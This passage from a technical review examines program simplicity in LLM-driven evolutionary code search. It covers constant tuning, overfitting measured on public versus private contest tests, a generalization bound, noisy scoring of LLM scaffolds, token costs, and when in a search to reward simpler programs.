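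The study did not test tuning as a way to get simpler code, however, and did not compare the lengths of the tuned and final programs. It tuned only the intermediate programs, but the final ones might also have improved, so a fair test would tune both. Tuning also does not make a program easier to explain, because a reader still has to work out why a constant is 0.99992.

A search can avoid part of the problem by fitting each candidate's constants before scoring it, as LLM-SR does for formulas. Kasenberg and colleagues also fitted each program's parameters to the behaviour data. Fitting requires many test runs per candidate instead of one.

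*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* also repeated the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the originals, typically reaching 76% of the original score. A user could generate several programs this way and keep the shortest one that scores well, but many would score well below the record.

### Do simpler programs cope better with unfamiliar inputs?

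There is a theoretical reason to expect that they do. A long program has room for special cases that suit only the test inputs, and there are far fewer short programs for a search to choose from by luck. For a score that is an average of independent results between 0 and 1, statistical learning theory gives this guarantee, with 95% confidence for all programs at once:

true score ≥ measured score − √((*L* × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2*n*))

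*L* is the program's length in bits and *n* is the number of test inputs. At 7 bits per character, a 300-character program has 2,100 bits. With 10,000 test inputs, its true score could be up to 0.27 below its measured score. For a 3,000-character program, the margin is 0.85, which guarantees almost nothing. Even the first margin is too wide to be very useful, and most searches use far fewer test inputs, which widens the margin. The formula gives short programs a smaller margin but does not show whether a particular long one will fail.

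The contest problems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* allow a direct check of overfitting, because the searches used public test cases and the contest organisers judge on private ones. The researchers rescored 30 results on the private tests. In 9 of them the private score had improved along with the public one, in 9 it had fallen although the public score rose, and in 12 it had not moved. According to the paper, two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but its own counts give three:

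| Framework | Results rescored | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 2 |

Six of the nine losses were small. But on one problem, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points while OpenEvolve gained 1,606, and on another OpenEvolve lost 1,995.

Program size probably doesn't explain these failures, since the typical ALE program did not grow during the search. A program can overfit through its constants alone, and a length penalty would not prevent this. The study did not compare the sizes of programs that overfitted and programs that didn't, so long programs could still be more likely to overfit.

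The results for bin packing are similar. Herrmann and Pallez found that both a readable 25-line evolved heuristic and a much shorter, opaque one transferred poorly.

Readable rules can sometimes generalise better than a neural network. Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, built imitations of two networks, POMO and LEHD, that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. In each imitation, several evolved programs assign probabilities to the possible next stops, and a small neural network sets each program's weight. For example, if one program gives stop A a probability of 70% and another gives it 20%, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the combined probability of A is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 57.5%.

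The imitations stayed close to the originals on problems of the training size, and the imitations of POMO did better than POMO on larger ones. Duan and colleagues suggest that the programs may be less tied to the training size than the network. Because they could read the rules, they could also edit them, and this improved the results further. These results are evidence for using code instead of networks, but they don't show that short code does better than long code. The small network that sets the weights is also still a black box.

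Noisy evaluation is another reason to prefer simple programs. Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to design "scaffolds", programs that answer maths contest questions through a series of calls to a language model. On the test questions, every evolved scaffold did worse than a simple handwritten one that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The searches had scored each scaffold on only three passes through a separate set of questions. When the researchers repeated this scoring with ten passes, the evolved scaffolds' accuracy fell, so luck had helped them get selected.

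With 30 questions and three passes, a scaffold that answers 70% correctly has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so a complicated scaffold that scores 73% is barely distinguishable from a simple one that scores 70%. In such cases, statisticians often use the one-standard-error rule, which picks the simplest candidate within one standard error of the best. Gideoni and colleagues instead propose more careful evaluation, and the two approaches work well together.

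### What length costs during the search

The runs in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* give a rough idea of how much long programs in the prompts add to the cost of a search, since the ALE searches started from much larger programs. These averages follow from the paper's totals:

| Tokens per model call | Mathematical tasks | ALE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8,100 | 21,600 |
| Output | 4,100 | 4,600 |

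The ALE tasks have inputs 2.7 times as long, but their outputs are only about a tenth longer. More than half of all output tokens were reasoning, which the model writes before its answer and which doesn't necessarily get longer when the program does. The two groups also differ in language and subject, so program length may not explain the whole gap.

Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. At hypothetical prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the average ALE run would cost about $7.40. Halving its input would save $1.80, or about a quarter. Shorter programs therefore reduce the cost, but by a much smaller percentage than the reduction in length.

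Search methods that show the model fewer programs also save input tokens. But the simple method by Gideoni and colleagues that puts earlier programs into its prompts did slightly better than the one that doesn't, even though each new program cost more to generate.

It is less clear whether a preference for short code speeds up the search. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, the final program on a mathematical task was typically only six edits from the starting program, and the run found it about three quarters of the way through its 100 steps. Most of the steps went into branches that did not lead to it. This preference would speed up the search if it cut those branches early, but slow it down if it rejected one of the six useful edits.

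A more obvious drawback of a separate simplification stage is the extra search steps. Kasenberg and colleagues stopped every AlphaEvolve run after 100,000 steps, so one search for fit followed by three for simplicity took up to 400,000 steps, four times as many as the search for fit alone. Producing only one simplified version would take about twice as many steps as the search for fit.

### When should the pressure start?

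A search that rewards simplicity from the start may discard an idea before it is complete, as a strong length penalty can. If the reward comes only at the end, the search has to remove the clutter that has built up by then. Recent studies differ in when they introduce the reward.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* scored programs on both fit and Halstead effort throughout the search, partly to avoid overfitting. The search started from a program that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The programs it found predicted the players' choices better than the models they were compared with.

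Kasenberg and colleagues did not reward simplicity until the second stage. They argue that this lets the search first reach accurate but complex programs, and they compare it to training neural networks with a complexity penalty that is introduced late. The simplification runs found simpler programs at each floor than the first stage had. But those runs also had extra steps and better starting programs, so the improvement does not show that late pressure works better than early pressure.

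Whenever their imitation of a network stops improving, Duan and colleagues add programs for situations that none of the existing ones handle, then drop programs that have become redundant. This gives new ideas time to develop and keeps the collection from growing without limit, but it doesn't limit the length of each program.

Late pressure can leave clutter even after a long clean-up. Kasenberg and colleagues checked their programs by making one small change at a time, such as deleting a line or replacing a result with zeros, and measuring the fit again. In the programs for human choices, the value of the chosen option seemed to change gradually:

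new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value)

The test showed that a simpler rule would do:

new value = reward

The first rule describes learning slowly from experience, and the second describes remembering the last reward. The leftover code suggested the wrong theory. After the correction, the model predicted that a person's last reward would encourage them to repeat a choice while earlier rewards would encourage them to switch, and the data confirmed this.

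A direct test of timing would give every version of the search the same number of steps. One version could reward fit and simplicity together for 200,000 steps, another could reward fit for the first 100,000 and simplicity for the rest, and a third could alternate between the two. All of them should fit the constants of every candidate, so that no version loses because of poor tuning. Researchers would then compare the lowest Halstead effort that each version reaches at several levels of fit on held-out data. Each version would need several runs, because one lucky idea early in a search could easily outweigh the effect of timing.
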